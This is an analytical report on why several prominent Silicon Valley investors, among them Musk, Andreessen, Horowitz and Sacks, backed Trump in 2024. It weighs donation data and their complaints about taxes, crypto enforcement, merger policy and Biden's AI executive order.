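# Why part of Silicon Valley turned to Trump in 2024: the competing explanations

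## Who moved toward Trump, and how large the shift was

In 2024 a group of well-known American technology investors and founders endorsed Donald Trump for president and helped fund the effort to elect him. Silicon Valley, the Northern California home of much of the US technology industry, had long leaned Democratic, and several people in the group had supported Hillary Clinton or Joe Biden in earlier elections. In this report, "tech right" means the technology investors, founders and executives who publicly backed Trump or the Republican Party in or after 2024, not the industry as a whole. Observers disagree about why members of the group moved toward Trump. Some point to a proposed tax on investment gains, or to the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency, mergers and AI. Others see cultural grievance or opportunism.

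Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the social network X, gave far more than anyone else. A Washington Post reporter said in an interview on SCETV that Musk "used to lean Democratic", and Musk has said he voted for Biden in 2020.

Most of the other people named are venture capitalists, who pool money from pension funds, endowments and rich families and invest it in young companies. Most of those companies fail, so the investors depend on the few that reach an exit, meaning a sale to another company or a stock market listing that lets investors turn their shares into cash. Anything that makes exits rarer or taxes the gains more heavily hurts the whole business.

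Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of the Valley's largest venture firms. Andreessen had endorsed Clinton in 2016. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) reports that by September 2024, both men's overall giving since 2020 leaned Republican. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* reported that Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and podcast host, called himself "apolitical" and had given to Democrats. According to the technology news site Pirate Wires (2024), Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, supported Clinton in 2016 and nobody in 2020. In 2024 he announced a $300,000 gift to Trump.

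It is less clear whether David Sacks, an investor who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Palihapitiya, is a convert. News stories often list him as one, and he gave money to Clinton in 2016, but *VCs backing Kamala Harris* (Parvini and O'Brien, 2024) describes him as a longtime conservative.

Two other prominent backers did not change sides in 2024, so counting them as converts overstates the shift. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, supported Trump in 2016, when Google's employees alone gave Clinton over $335,000 in three months, according to a count cited by Fortune (2016). In 2022 he put $15 million behind a former employee's Republican Senate campaign. Doug Leone, a former managing partner of Sequoia, had also backed Trump before 2024.

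### The summer of 2024

On June 6 Sacks and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco. Tickets cost up to $300,000, and about 80 people came. A Republican official told the Los Angeles Times that the evening raised $12 million. The guests included executives of the crypto exchange Coinbase and JD Vance, an Ohio senator who had once worked at Thiel's investment firm. Leone endorsed Trump the same month. Maguire gave $500,000 in June to a new committee called America PAC, and Leone gave it $1 million.

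Musk's America PAC was a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate. As Fortune (2024) explained, a recent Federal Election Commission opinion had loosened that condition by letting campaigns and super PACs work together on canvassing, which means sending people door to door to bring out voters. A very rich supporter could now pay for a core part of a presidential campaign. Trump's campaign was short of money and handed much of its canvassing to outside groups, chiefly Musk's.

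Abram Brown, an editor at the technology news outlet The Information, doubted the talk of a Republican wave until Biden did badly in his June 27 debate with Trump. Brown had written that donations showed no swing and that Andreessen and Palihapitiya had made their leanings clear long before. After the debate, he expected a real but quiet shift, without an enormous swing in donations.

On July 13 a gunman shot and wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed Trump later that day. Trump chose Vance as his running mate on July 15. On July 16 Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast, citing taxes and the regulation of crypto and AI, and Fortune (2024) reported that they planned a significant donation. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the support came after the shooting and the choice of Vance. That is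 true of Andreessen and Horowitz, but Musk endorsed Trump two days before the choice of Vance. Sacks, Leone and Maguire had all committed to Trump by the end of June, so neither event can explain their decisions.

The mood among investors changed within days of July 21, when Biden withdrew and Vice President Kamala Harris took his place. Clark wrote in *Venture Capitalists Swap AI Valuations for Political Debates* that the whole Valley had seemed to be behind Trump a week earlier, but now its Democrats were speaking up. By September more than 700 venture capitalists had voiced support for a campaign called "VCs for Kamala". Its founder, Leslie Feinzaig, told Parvini and O'Brien that she started it because "the loudest voices" were beginning to sound as if they spoke for the entire industry. Investors from the same firm also disagreed. John O'Farrell, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz,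 came out for Harris, and Michael Moritz, for years Leone's partner at Sequoia, wrote that tech leaders who supported Trump were making "a big mistake".

### What founders believed in 2017

A survey from the last week of February 2017, a month after Trump first took office, provides an unusually good baseline for measuring the shift among technology founders. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, the political economists Broockman and Malhotra and the journalist Ferenstein asked founders and chief executives about their politics. They drew a random sample from Crunchbase, a professional database of technology companies, wrote to 4,245 people and got 691 replies, a response rate of 16 percent. After they dropped respondents who were neither US citizens nor residents, about 600 remained, most of them millionaires. For comparison, they put the same questions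 to 1,152 large and small political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

Of the founders, 75.2 percent had supported Clinton in 2016 and 8.8 percent Trump. Their views on policy were odder than that split suggests. Large majorities wanted higher taxes on people making over $250,000 a year (76 percent) and over $1 million (83 percent), and 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Yet 82 percent also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to lose influence, against 18 percent of Democratic donors. One question made respondents choose among four combinations:

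| Should government regulate business tightly, and should it tax the wealthy to fund social programs? | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Redistribute, but do not regulate | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate, but do not redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

No other group in the study, rich or otherwise, gave majority support to the second combination.

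An experiment suggests that founders don't dislike regulation simply because it costs them money. The researchers asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber, the ride-hailing company, to raise its fares when demand is high, and asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise the price of flowers on a holiday. Only Uber is a technology company, so founders who were simply defending their own industry should have been more lenient with it. Instead, 93 percent called Uber's pricing fair and 96 percent said the same of the florists'. The public was far less approving, with only 43 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans accepting Uber's practice, and majorities in both parties calling the florists' pricing unfair.

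This rules out the crudest version of the self-interest theory, but not a subtler one. People who make a living by setting prices have reason to favor free pricing everywhere, and they give up nothing by applying that opinion to florists. A 2018 survey of Stanford undergraduates offers some evidence against this subtler version. Computer science students shared many of the founders' views and biology students did not, although most of the computer science students could not yet have had a company to protect. Broockman and colleagues claim only that values matter in addition to interests.

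The survey is also limited here because it covered people who start and run companies, while most of the well-known figures who moved toward Trump in 2024 invest in them.

The researchers expected founders with these views to stay in the Democratic Party and change it. In an interview for *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand 2020), Malhotra predicted that as the party came to rely on their donations, they would push it to the right on regulation and support it on nearly everything else. By November 2023 he was less sure. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra 2023), he used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between members who try to change an organization from the inside and members who leave it. The industry had worked successfully from the inside under Barack Obama, but under Biden it faced antitrust suits and a more hostile party. Malhotra also suspected that technology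 elites had moved right on pandemic restrictions, racial equity and free speech, though he said he had no survey evidence. He concluded that they now fitted neither party and might lose political influence as a result.

Only the first half of that conclusion fits what followed rather well. Within eight months, Trump had chosen a former venture capitalist as his running mate, and Sacks later became the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency.

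### Counting the shift

Early counts of donations showed almost no move to the right. On June 19, 2024, Pirate Wires published a tally of donations by the Valley's most influential venture capitalists. So far that year they had given $11.9 million to Democrats and $2.8 million to Republicans, and their Republican giving had fallen steeply since 2021 and 2022. The site's founder, Mike Solana, works at Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, so the site had no obvious reason to play down a move to the right. The tally also shows that over eleven years these investors gave only about 20 percent more to Democrats than to Republicans, and gave more to Republicans in four of those years, so their past giving was not solidly Democratic. However, the tally ends before the debate, the shooting and the July endorsements.

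The figures in the Los Angeles Times also date from before the summer, and they cover the whole country, not just Silicon Valley. They come from OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan group that tracks money in US politics, and count donations from people who work in "communications and electronics", a sector that includes technology companies. In data released on May 21, 2024, these people had given $18.1 million to Biden and $1.4 million to Trump, including money given to groups supporting them. Republicans as a whole received 22.1 percent of the $25.8 million total, so most of the sector's Republican money in the presidential race had gone to candidates other than Trump.

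The newspaper did a separate analysis of Silicon Valley itself, counting donors instead of dollars. In eight cities, including San Jose, Palo Alto and Mountain View, only about 3 percent of those who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following cycle. This is a rough guide to the technology industry, because many residents of these cities work in other fields and the analysis leaves out San Francisco, where Sacks lives.

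The totals for the full election cycle look similar. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2024) reported the day after the election, using OpenSecrets data, that over 70 percent of venture capitalists' donations went to Democrats. OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups* puts the Democratic share at 79 percent for communications and electronics. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025), reported a similar figure in August 2025 and about the same ratio at Google and Microsoft.

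OpenSecrets calculates the 79 percent figure, the most quoted evidence that technology stayed Democratic, only from gifts to candidates and parties. The figure excludes $161.7 million of the sector's $492.7 million, which went to outside groups such as super PACs. It also excludes Musk, the biggest technology donor in the country, who gave $1 million directly and $290 million to outside groups, according to GoLocalProv's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*. His outside giving is larger than the entire sector's outside total, so OpenSecrets must count him under another industry, perhaps transportation because of Tesla.

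The Guardian counted $394.1 million of technology money in the 2024 election, of which about $243 million, or 62 percent, came from Musk. Republicans would have come out ahead in this count even if every other donor in it had given only to Democrats. As an illustration, if the other donors had split their $151.1 million evenly between the parties, the industry would look 81 percent Republican with Musk included and evenly divided without him.

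Who ranks as the Valley's largest donor depends on the cutoff date. Brice and Rapp ranked its individual donors from 2020 to September 20, 2024. Two Democrats, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, ranked highest with more than $55 million each, followed by Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz. A month later, filings showed that Musk had put about $70 million into the race, more than either Hoffman or Moskovitz had given in four years.

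Studies of the very rich, which include super PAC money, show the largest swing. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) found that more than 80 percent of federal giving by the 100 richest Americans went to Republicans in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, put the share at 70 percent for the top 100 billionaire families. Both figures cover all industries, including oil and casinos as well as software.

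The Post also reports that billionaires who had made their money in technology or finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, but about $509 million more to Republicans in 2024, a swing of nearly $700 million. The article doesn't make clear whether the $509 million includes Musk's $294 million. If it does, the Republican lead without him was still about $215 million and the swing about $400 million, so the change did not come from Musk alone. But these figures combine Wall Street with Silicon Valley. They also don't measure how many donors switched sides, because the swing would grow even if lifelong Republicans simply gave more or Democrats gave less.

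Further down the income scale, donations show little sign of a shift toward Trump. BuzzFeed News' *Clinton Receives Thirty Times As Much Tech Cash As Trump* reported that workers at twenty technology companies gave Clinton about $4.4 million and Trump $146,000 in 2016, a ratio of thirty to one. In September 2024, ThePrint published similar OpenSecrets figures for individual companies. Employees of Google's parent company and their families had given Harris $2.16 million, nearly forty times what they gave Trump. The ratio was about twelve to one at Microsoft and about nine to one at Amazon.

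Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, swung 8 points toward Trump in 2024. California as a whole swung by the same amount, so the county's shift doesn't require an explanation specific to technology. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that Harris won the county by 68 percent to 28. Biden had won over 72 percent there in 2020. The county's vote is an imperfect measure of the industry's views, since most people who vote there are not founders or investors. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents part of the Valley in Congress, put Trump's support in its technology community at a "third or less", but that was a politician's estimate in the middle of a campaign.

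The size of the shift thus depends on whether it is measured in dollars, donors, employees or voters. The money of the richest moved a long way, while most donors and employees stayed where they were and the Valley's voters drifted with their state. An explanation has to account for why a small number of very rich people, most of them investors or owners, moved toward Trump, and why many others in the same business, under the same taxes and regulators, did not.

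## The business grievances of 2024: taxes, crypto and mergers

*Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) is the fullest explanation any 2024 donor gave for backing Trump. Horowitz and Andreessen endorsed him in this podcast episode of about 90 minutes, which Fortune reported they made to explain their decision to partners, friends and even family. They spoke for what their firm calls "Little Tech", start-ups and their investors as opposed to the largest technology companies. Their three main complaints about Biden were a proposed tax on unrealized gains, AI rules that they thought would give a few giants control of the market, and a crackdown on cryptocurrency.

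Andreessen put the tax first, calling it "sort of the final straw for me". But he added that it tipped him "on top of everything else", so it was not necessarily his biggest grievance. Mergers were not among the three main complaints. *Venture-Backed Trumpism* (Tarnoff, 2024), an essay in The New York Review of Books, points out that Andreessen has also objected to regulators who stop big companies from buying start-ups, but it was mostly outside observers who made merger policy a leading explanation.

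The two men also had reason to present their venture firm's grievances as founders' own, because founders choose whose money to take. Not everyone in their audience accepted the argument. Mathews (2024), in *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump*, quotes Merci Grace, a former venture capitalist, who "felt betrayed that they'd trade us away for more money".

### The tax on unrealized gains

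In March 2024 Biden's budget proposed a minimum tax of 25 percent on the total income, including unrealized gains, of people worth more than $100 million. An unrealized gain is the rise in value of an asset its owner has not sold. US law taxes a gain only when the owner sells, and if the owner dies first the gain may escape income tax entirely. NSTP's *Treasury Releases Fiscal 2025 Greenbook*, a summary for tax professionals, says the proposed tax would have applied to the wealthiest 0.01 percent of taxpayers and raised $502.7 billion over ten years.

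Andreessen objected that founders would not have the cash to pay the proposed tax on unrealized gains. A founder might own nothing except shares in her own private company that cost her nothing and are worth $150 million on paper after the latest round of investment. As Andreessen described the tax, she would owe a quarter of that, $37.5 million, and would have to sell part of the company to pay. She would have to sell again each time new investors raised the valuation. He argued that nobody would start a company on those terms when Google pays well in cash, and so venture capital "just ends". He also expected the $100 million threshold to fall over time and the rate to rise.

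The actual proposal was much milder. The Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024) describes a phase-in that would cap the tax at half of a person's wealth above $100 million. This founder is $50 million over that threshold, so she would owe $25 million, which she could pay in nine annual installments of about $2.8 million. The payments would count toward the capital gains tax due when she sold, and if the company collapsed she would get money back.

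She could also choose to pay nothing until she sold. Anyone with less than 20 percent of their wealth in tradable assets, such as listed shares, could leave their other assets out of the calculation. They would then owe an extra charge of up to 10 percent of the gain when they sold those assets. If the founder sold for $150 million at the existing top rate of 23.8 percent, she would owe $35.7 million in ordinary capital gains tax, and the charge could add $15 million. That is a large tax increase, but she would not have to sell shares to pay tax on shares she still held.

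The option to wait would have done less for people with a lot of listed stock, who would have owed tax on their private holdings too. Successful investors probably fit that description better than first-time founders. The same budget proposed taxing carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that its managers keep, as ordinary income instead of at the lower rate for capital gains. Venture capitalists earn much of their money from carried interest. The proposals could therefore have raised the donors' own taxes, even though Andreessen overstated the danger to founders.

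Tarnoff suggests another reason for venture capitalists to dislike the tax. Investors usually set a start-up's value and have an interest in setting it high, but under Biden's plan a high valuation would bring a high tax bill, and the tax authority would make the final decision on the valuation. The Treasury's text supports only part of this. In most cases, the valuation would start at the price investors had agreed to in the last investment round and rise automatically each year. Even so, if a company raised money in a boom and then declined, its owners could owe tax on a price that nobody would now pay, unless they won an appeal.

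It is harder to believe that the tax caused the shift, because it was not about to become law. Alston & Bird's *Green Book Previews Biden's 2025 Tax Reform Debate* (2024) expected no action, since Republicans controlled the House. Tarnoff gave the tax "no chance" in Congress, much less the Supreme Court. The proposal was also not new. Hodes's *President releases fiscal year 2025 Green Book budget* (2024) noted that every tax proposal in the previous year's budget was back, including the minimum tax on the wealthy. The tax is therefore a poor explanation for why people changed sides in the summer of 2024.

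Someone who believes Andreessen could reply that donors think about the next Congress, not the current one. The tax on $1 billion of gains would be $250 million, so even a 2 percent chance of having to pay it has an expected cost of $5 million, five times what Leone gave America PAC that June. But one donation barely changes the odds of an election, and the donor would get the same tax relief if others paid for the victory.

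Trump's victory ended Biden's proposal, and his administration generally moved to lower taxes. In 2025 the Star Tribune's *How the Trump administration is giving even more tax breaks to the wealthy* reported that the Treasury had given tax relief to foreign investors in US real estate and withdrawn rules that kept multinationals from claiming the same losses in several countries. Neither change was specific to start-ups. The idea of taxing unrealized gains survived in Congress in two proposals that did not become law. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in May 2025 proposed a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, and a Senate bill published in October would have stopped the very rich from deferring tax on their gains (Congress, 2025).

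### Crypto enforcement

The crypto grievance was mainly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, and with Gary Gensler, its chair under Biden. A company that sells securities, such as shares, has to register with the SEC and tell buyers about its finances. Crypto companies sell digital tokens, and they disagreed with the SEC about whether tokens are securities. Under a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, something is a security, roughly, if people put in money expecting to profit from someone else's efforts. Gensler thought most tokens met this test, which would mean that many crypto companies had been breaking the law for years.

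Andreessen and Horowitz accused the SEC of "going outside the law" by bringing case after case instead of setting clear rules. They also blamed the White House. Biden had vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold clients' crypto, even though Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had voted for it. Others in the industry complained that banks would not do business with crypto companies.

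Andreessen Horowitz had a great deal of money at stake in crypto. Andreessen acknowledged on the podcast that the firm is one of the world's largest crypto investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why some Silicon Valley investors are backing the Trump-Vance campaign*. Splinter's *The Political Economy of Why Silicon Valley Turned MAGA* estimated that $9 billion of the firm's assets would be stranded if the crypto industry failed, about a fifth of the $43 billion that Tarnoff says it managed.

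Crypto also has an advantage over the tax as an explanation, because a president can change enforcement without Congress. Trump promised to fire Gensler, and the Republican platform promised to end the "unAmerican Crypto crackdown". Trump had only recently come to support crypto. In 2021 he called bitcoin a "scam against the dollar" (CNN, *A rash of tech billionaires are pivoting to Trump*), but by spring 2024 his campaign was accepting crypto donations.

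The link with crypto is easy to see in the case of Ryan Selkis, a convert outside Andreessen Horowitz who founded the crypto research company Messari. Selkis had once supported Biden. He became one of Gensler's angriest critics, calling him a "rat" and a "fraud", and in May 2024 he spoke at a Trump event at Mar-a-Lago.

Critics replied that the industry had brought the crackdown on itself. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, exposing a fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and Sequoia wrote off its $210 million investment. Splinter also pointed out that the SEC had won several court cases over its authority. These points bear on whether the industry's complaint was fair, but they do little to show that it was insincere, since people can resent regulation even when it is justified.

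A more serious problem is that other crypto investors, including Reid Hoffman and Mark Cuban, stayed with the Democrats, as Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) reported. Cuban thought regulation was a pretext and called the move to Trump "a bitcoin play". He expected lower taxes, higher tariffs and geopolitical uncertainty to push up the price of bitcoin, which would benefit its owners whoever ran the SEC. But he offered no evidence about anyone's holdings, and a venture firm with stakes in crypto start-ups has more to fear from the SEC than someone who only owns bitcoin. Crypto also does little to explain the support of Musk, whose main businesses are cars and rockets.

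The crypto industry's political spending did not favor one party. It went mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC that concentrated on Congress and stayed out of the presidential race. Andreessen Horowitz had put nearly $50 million into political committees by July 2024, most of it into Fairshake, according to Karpf's *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* puts Fairshake's total for the cycle at $260 million, three times what the pro-Israel group AIPAC raised.

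Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and smaller sums against two House Democrats, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush. The ads did not mention blockchain, the technology behind crypto. Yet The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics* also describes a sister group, Protect Progress, set up for Democrats. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes a former Coinbase employee who told Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker that the aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive", meaning reelection.

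Andreessen Horowitz gave tens of millions of dollars to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, before endorsing Trump. The spending shows that the firm cared about crypto and had a way to pursue the issue without him. Still, a new president could replace Gensler as SEC chair, which friendly members of Congress could not do.

The crypto donors got most of what they wanted. In December 2024, All-In's *New SEC Chair, Bitcoin, xAI Supercomputer, UnitedHealth CEO murder* discussed Trump's choice of Paul Atkins to replace Gensler at the SEC. A year later, Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump*, a commentary hostile to both Trump and the industry, said the administration had all but shut down enforcement against crypto companies. The last Democrat on the SEC had told The New York Times that the industry "can effectively get away with anything". But by then Trump had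 his own money at stake in crypto, so he might have eased enforcement whatever his donors wanted. In Fresh Air's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026), the host cited an estimate by George Packer of The Atlantic that Trump's crypto wealth had grown by at least $7.5 billion since 2024.

### Mergers and the shortage of exits

Venture capitalists struggle to raise a new fund until exits have paid back investors in earlier ones. By 2024 exits were so rare that the journalist Dan Primack described a "liquidity drought".

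Many investors blamed Lina Khan, whom Biden had chosen to lead the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Under Khan, the FTC sued Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and challenged several large acquisitions. It tried and failed to stop Microsoft from buying the game maker Activision Blizzard for $69 billion. Activision was not a start-up, but Splinter argues that cases like this also discouraged smaller deals, because the biggest technology companies knew that regulators would look closely at anything they bought. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the offers that companies decided not to make.

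Losing these buyers matters to venture investors because an acquisition can rescue a start-up that would do badly on the stock market. Tarnoff gives the example of WhatsApp, which Facebook bought for $22 billion in 2014, partly to stop it from becoming a rival. Such deals also make "Little Tech" an awkward slogan, because investors want the giants weak enough for a start-up to overtake them but rich and worried enough to buy it at a high price. Andreessen has accused Biden both of favoring big companies and of preventing them from buying small ones. Tarnoff doesn't consider this hypocrisy, because a venture capitalist has both interests.

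Interest rates explain the shortage of exits at least as well as Khan's merger policy does. When rates are close to zero, safe investments pay almost nothing, so investors are more willing to back companies that may not make a profit for years. Higher rates make those distant profits worth less and safe investments more attractive. US venture funds raised $128.3 billion in 2021 and a record $173 billion in 2022. Rates began to climb that year, and in 2023 fundraising fell by 60 percent, to roughly $69 billion. Khan took office in June 2021, so the record came in her first full calendar year.

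Khan may well have worsened the drought in start-up sales and listings, but she did not start it. Stock market listings dried up too, and the FTC does not decide whether a company may list. If merger policy had been the main obstacle, more start-ups should have listed instead, but many were in no condition to do so. The office-rental company WeWork, once valued at $47 billion, listed at $9 billion and went bankrupt two years later. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were also cutting costs, which gave them reasons to buy less regardless of merger policy.

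Donors could still have acted on the belief that she had. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist and former campaign manager, told Mathews that "under Trump, there was a ton of liquidity" and under Biden there was not. He did not think either president necessarily deserved the credit or blame, but he expected people to vote on their own experience. Tusk himself planned to give to Harris.

The candidates' positions make the merger explanation weaker still. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, admired Khan and wanted to break up Google. The Economist's *JD Vance's rise to Republican VP pick has Silicon Valley tech bros gloating* said he promised "more of the same" on antitrust. Yet Thiel, Sacks and Musk had lobbied Trump to choose him. Either they cared more about other things or they assumed Trump would overrule him. Hoffman, one of Harris's largest donors, said publicly that he hoped she would replace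 Khan. Truthdig's *Beware Silicon Valley's 2012 Nostalgia* describes wealthy donors who disliked Biden's antitrust and tax policies and became enthusiastic once Harris was the candidate. Investors in both camps wanted Khan gone, so that wish alone cannot explain why some chose Trump.

Trump replaced Khan as FTC chair in January 2025, but her opponents did not get the complete change in policy they had hoped for. In December 2025 Public Notice reported that the administration was continuing some of the existing cases against technology companies, though none had seriously hurt them. Investors could also cash out through stock market listings, which do not depend on the FTC approving a merger. In May 2026 Fortune was previewing a record listing for Musk's SpaceX.

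### How contemporaries ranked them

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the center-left technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told CNN in July 2024 that the two biggest "pain points" were antitrust and crypto. He thought the donors would probably have stayed with Biden if they had felt he paid more attention to their industry. His list may differ from the one on the podcast because he was describing people in technology generally.

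Others gave more weight to the tax. Raines, in *Silicon Valley bigwigs like Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk have 100 million reasons*, thought it might have been the last straw for many of the biggest names. Semafor warned against reducing the shift to taxes, and Jacobin's *Tech Turncoats* (2024) left them out, giving crypto and AI as Andreessen and Horowitz's reasons. A person familiar with the pair's plans also told the Financial Times that there was "so much at stake on the crypto side" and mentioned the growth of AI.

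The two men's statements after the election fit this second account better. The firm's summary of their November 12 episode, *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), lists AI, crypto and defense as the areas where they expected start-ups to benefit most. Taxes are not on the list, but this is weak evidence because Trump's victory had already removed the threat.

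Crypto is the best supported of the three business grievances as an explanation for Andreessen Horowitz's support for Trump. The firm had billions of dollars at risk, had already spent heavily on the issue, and was backing a candidate who could change the policy himself. But the grievance did not rule out later support for Harris. Horowitz had said in July that the future of the business was "literally at stake", yet in October Fortune reported that he would donate to Harris's campaign.

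## How much AI regulation mattered

AI regulation was the other main complaint on the July 2024 podcast and has become the most disputed of the three. In later interviews, Andreessen said the threat to AI was what drew him and Horowitz into politics. Critics reply that the Trump administration later restricted AI more than Biden had, and that the investors kept supporting Trump anyway.

### The Biden AI order

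Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its most contested section covered any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The company had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

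TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) describes the order's terms as voluntary, while Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes an instruction to test models and share the results before release. Platformer's description is closer to the truth, because the reporting rules rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from businesses. But nobody needed the government's permission to release a model.

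Hetzner (2024) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* that Andreessen thought the order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. The worry was that Google or Microsoft can afford the lawyers and staff that regulation requires, while a start-up can't. Investors also suspected that reporting requirements would lead to licensing, and they had some reason to. In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, so his smaller rivals had reason to wonder whether they would get a license.

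The order put most of the burden on the largest companies, since few start-ups could afford to train a model big enough to reach its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold did not limit how many operations a developer could use, although the podcast's chapter list, published by The Ben & Marc Show (2024), refers to an order "limiting math operations in AI".

Andreessen also opposed AI regulation before the order. TechCrunch points out that he had warned against it in a June 2023 essay. The order may still have convinced him that the danger came from Biden.

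### What officials allegedly said

In May 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington to raise their concerns with senior White House staff. On the July podcast they said they had met officials including Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Andreessen described the meetings at least four times over the next six months, and his account changed.

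In July, Andreessen and Horowitz said they had argued that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, would mean restricting math. By what Andreessen called a "verbatim" account, the reply was that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Horowitz's complaint that White House officials thought they knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies could field big models.

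By late November, Andreessen was describing the officials' forecast as a ban. The Washington Examiner column *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said of AI start-ups, "there's no way that we're going to permit that to happen". In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that they had said "flat out" not to fund AI start-ups, and that they planned to wrap two or three big companies in a "government cocoon", safe from competition and under government control. In January 2025 he repeated the claim about start-ups to Ross Douthat of The New York Times, in an interview that Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces at length. This time he described the threat to classify math as conditional, something officials would do "if we need to".

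AI also rose in Andreessen's ranking of reasons. In July he put the tax first. When Rogan asked him in November what a person does after a meeting like that, he answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" By January he said that the attack on crypto had only puzzled them, and that "we realized we had to get involved in politics" when AI was threatened.

The later versions oversimplify what happened. The endorsement came two months after the meetings, and about ten days after a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in New Jersey. The firm's earlier political spending on crypto through Fairshake is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it entered politics because of AI rather than crypto.

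But AI was already a major topic in July, when the chapter list gave it about 20 minutes, compared with 15 for crypto and 13 for the tax. Andreessen may have stressed it more later because people sympathize more with a story about officials who want to outlaw start-ups than with a complaint about taxes on the very rich.

Horowitz's own version is narrower. In an interview recorded in February 2026 and excerpted in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), he recalled telling a White House official that restricting models meant outlawing some math. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), the firm's summary of the same conversation, also refers to a single official. In his account, the official said the government had this power, not that it planned to use it. The power also has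 a precedent, because US law has since 1946 treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created.

### The case against Andreessen's account

Altman disputed the account on Weiss's podcast later in December 2024. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had attended meetings between the administration and AI companies and said he had heard nothing like a plan to let only a few companies build AI. He doubted the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan.

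Altman is not a neutral witness, because OpenAI would have been one of the few companies protected under the alleged deal. But he had little reason to protect Biden's reputation. He had just confirmed a $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund, and in the same interview he called the Biden administration "not that effective". More importantly, he was describing different meetings, so he could deny that OpenAI had such a deal but couldn't say what an official had told Andreessen.

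In an interview with Klein (2025), *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, former Biden White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan stressed competition with China, national security and the need for both safety measures and preparation. These general aims can't settle what somebody said in a private meeting.

The administration's actions are better evidence, and they were much milder than what Andreessen recalled. It never banned the funding of AI start-ups or classified any field of mathematics. The order had required a review of models that anyone can download and modify, which a Commerce Department agency finished on July 30, 2024. Investors worried most about restrictions on these "open" models, because start-ups build on them. The agency recommended monitoring the models for danger but not restricting them. Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump two weeks earlier, so the report came too late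 to reassure them.

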